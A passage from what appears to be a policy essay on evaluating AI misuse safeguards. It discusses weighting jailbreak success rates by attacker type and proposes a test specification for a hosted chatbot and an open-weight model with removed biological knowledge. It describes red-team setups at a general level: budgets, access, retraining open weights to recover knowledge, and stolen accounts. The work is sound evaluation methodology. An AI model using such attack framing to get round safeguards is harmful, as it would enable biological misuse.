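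Publishing every result avoids both mistakes, but readers who want a single number may take the average, which is 45% for A, 37% for B and 32% for C. The homework service would then choose C, although B blocks more of the attacks it faces. The average gives equal weight to someone who knows the filter's exact settings and someone who copies from a forum, as if both were equally common.

It would be better to weight the results by how many attempts each attacker makes and how much harm each success does. Suppose that in a year people make 10,000 attempts with copied jailbreaks and 10 with attacks they have practised. B lets through about 205 of these attempts and C about 1,002, so B is better if every success does the same harm. If one success with a practised attack does as much harm as 1,000 with copied jailbreaks, the weighted totals are 4,700 for B and 2,500 for C, so C is better.

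Nobody knows these weights precisely, and they differ between services, so a developer should publish the result for every attacker and let readers apply their own weights. As with Zhang's attacker profiles, it should also announce before the test which result will decide whether it releases the system.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research group GovAI, also recommends publishing results for each major version of a service, because a company may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. It further recommends reporting how often the safeguards block harmless requests, which would expose a filter that does well only by blocking nearly everything. The report suggests combining the results into overall "safeguard levels" to judge whether a service is protected well enough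 against particular attackers. These levels would be convenient, but they could hide the same differences that an average hides unless the separate results appear next to them.

### A worked specification

The table below is a proposed specification for two tests, one for a hosted chatbot and one for an open-weight model whose developer has tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The proposal develops the first step in UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which is to state what the safeguards must achieve. No standards body has adopted the proposal, and the numbers are examples.

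| | Hosted chatbot | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get detailed answers to 100 harmful requests that specialists wrote and the developer hasn't seen | Recover the removed knowledge, measured with questions that neither the developer nor the attacker has seen |
| Success measure | Number of answers about as useful as those of the same model without safeguards, and the hours needed | Share of questions answered correctly, and the amount of retraining needed |
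| Knowledge | How the refusal training, filters and monitoring work | Everything about the model and the removal method |
| Secret withheld | The filters' current thresholds | None |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts, and a practice copy of the system with different thresholds | The weights, with freedom to edit and retrain them |
| Feedback | The chatbot's replies, but no filter scores from the real system | Anything the attacker can measure on practice questions |
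| Budget | 300 hours and $30,000 for each tester, with time added for bans | 300 hours and $30,000 for each tester, including computing |
| Who built the attack | Outside specialists whose pay rises with their success | Outside specialists who didn't design the removal method |
| Control | The same model without safeguards, and a search engine | A model of the same design that never saw the hazardous texts |
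| When to retest | Continuously, and after any change to the model, filters or access | Before release, and again when a stronger attack appears |

The table describes the attacker whose result decides whether the developer can make its claim. In the hosted test, a second group would use only published jailbreaks, and a third would also get the thresholds and the filters' scores. In the open-weight test, a second group would only write prompts, and a third would compress the model or retrain it on unrelated text. The developer would publish all the results.

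The $30,000 budget comes from Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice, but the testers are specialists. They stand in for the more skilled people whose jailbreaks and retrained models a novice could copy. Clymer and colleagues also suggest that testers shouldn't own shares in the company, and that the company shouldn't train its safeguards on the testers' attacks except through its normal patching, because the safeguards might then work only against those testers.

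Before each test, the developer needs to publish a rule for what counts as failure. For example, the rule could be that the hosted chatbot fails if any of five testers gets useful answers to ten of the 100 requests within 300 hours, including the time added for bans. This rule uses the best tester's result rather than the average because other people can copy a successful jailbreak. If the company also offers approved researchers a version with weaker safeguards, that version needs its own test, perhaps with an attacker who has stolen a researcher's account.

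The open-weight model needs two rules because its developer may be making two claims. The first is that the knowledge is gone. That claim could fail if the model scores more than three percentage points above the control after the same retraining, provided the test has enough questions to make such a small difference meaningful. The second is that the model is safe to release. Suppose the control scores 45% after retraining and the released model scores 46%. The developer has removed the knowledge, but if a model scoring 45% can give a novice serious help, the released model still isn't safe. The test for the second claim should also let the attacker put relevant scientific papers in the prompt, since a real attacker could do that without retraining.

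After retesting, the developer of the hosted chatbot can repair it, but the developer of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded can only correct the published score and improve the test of the next model. Developers of open-weight models should therefore leave a larger margin for error in the test before release.
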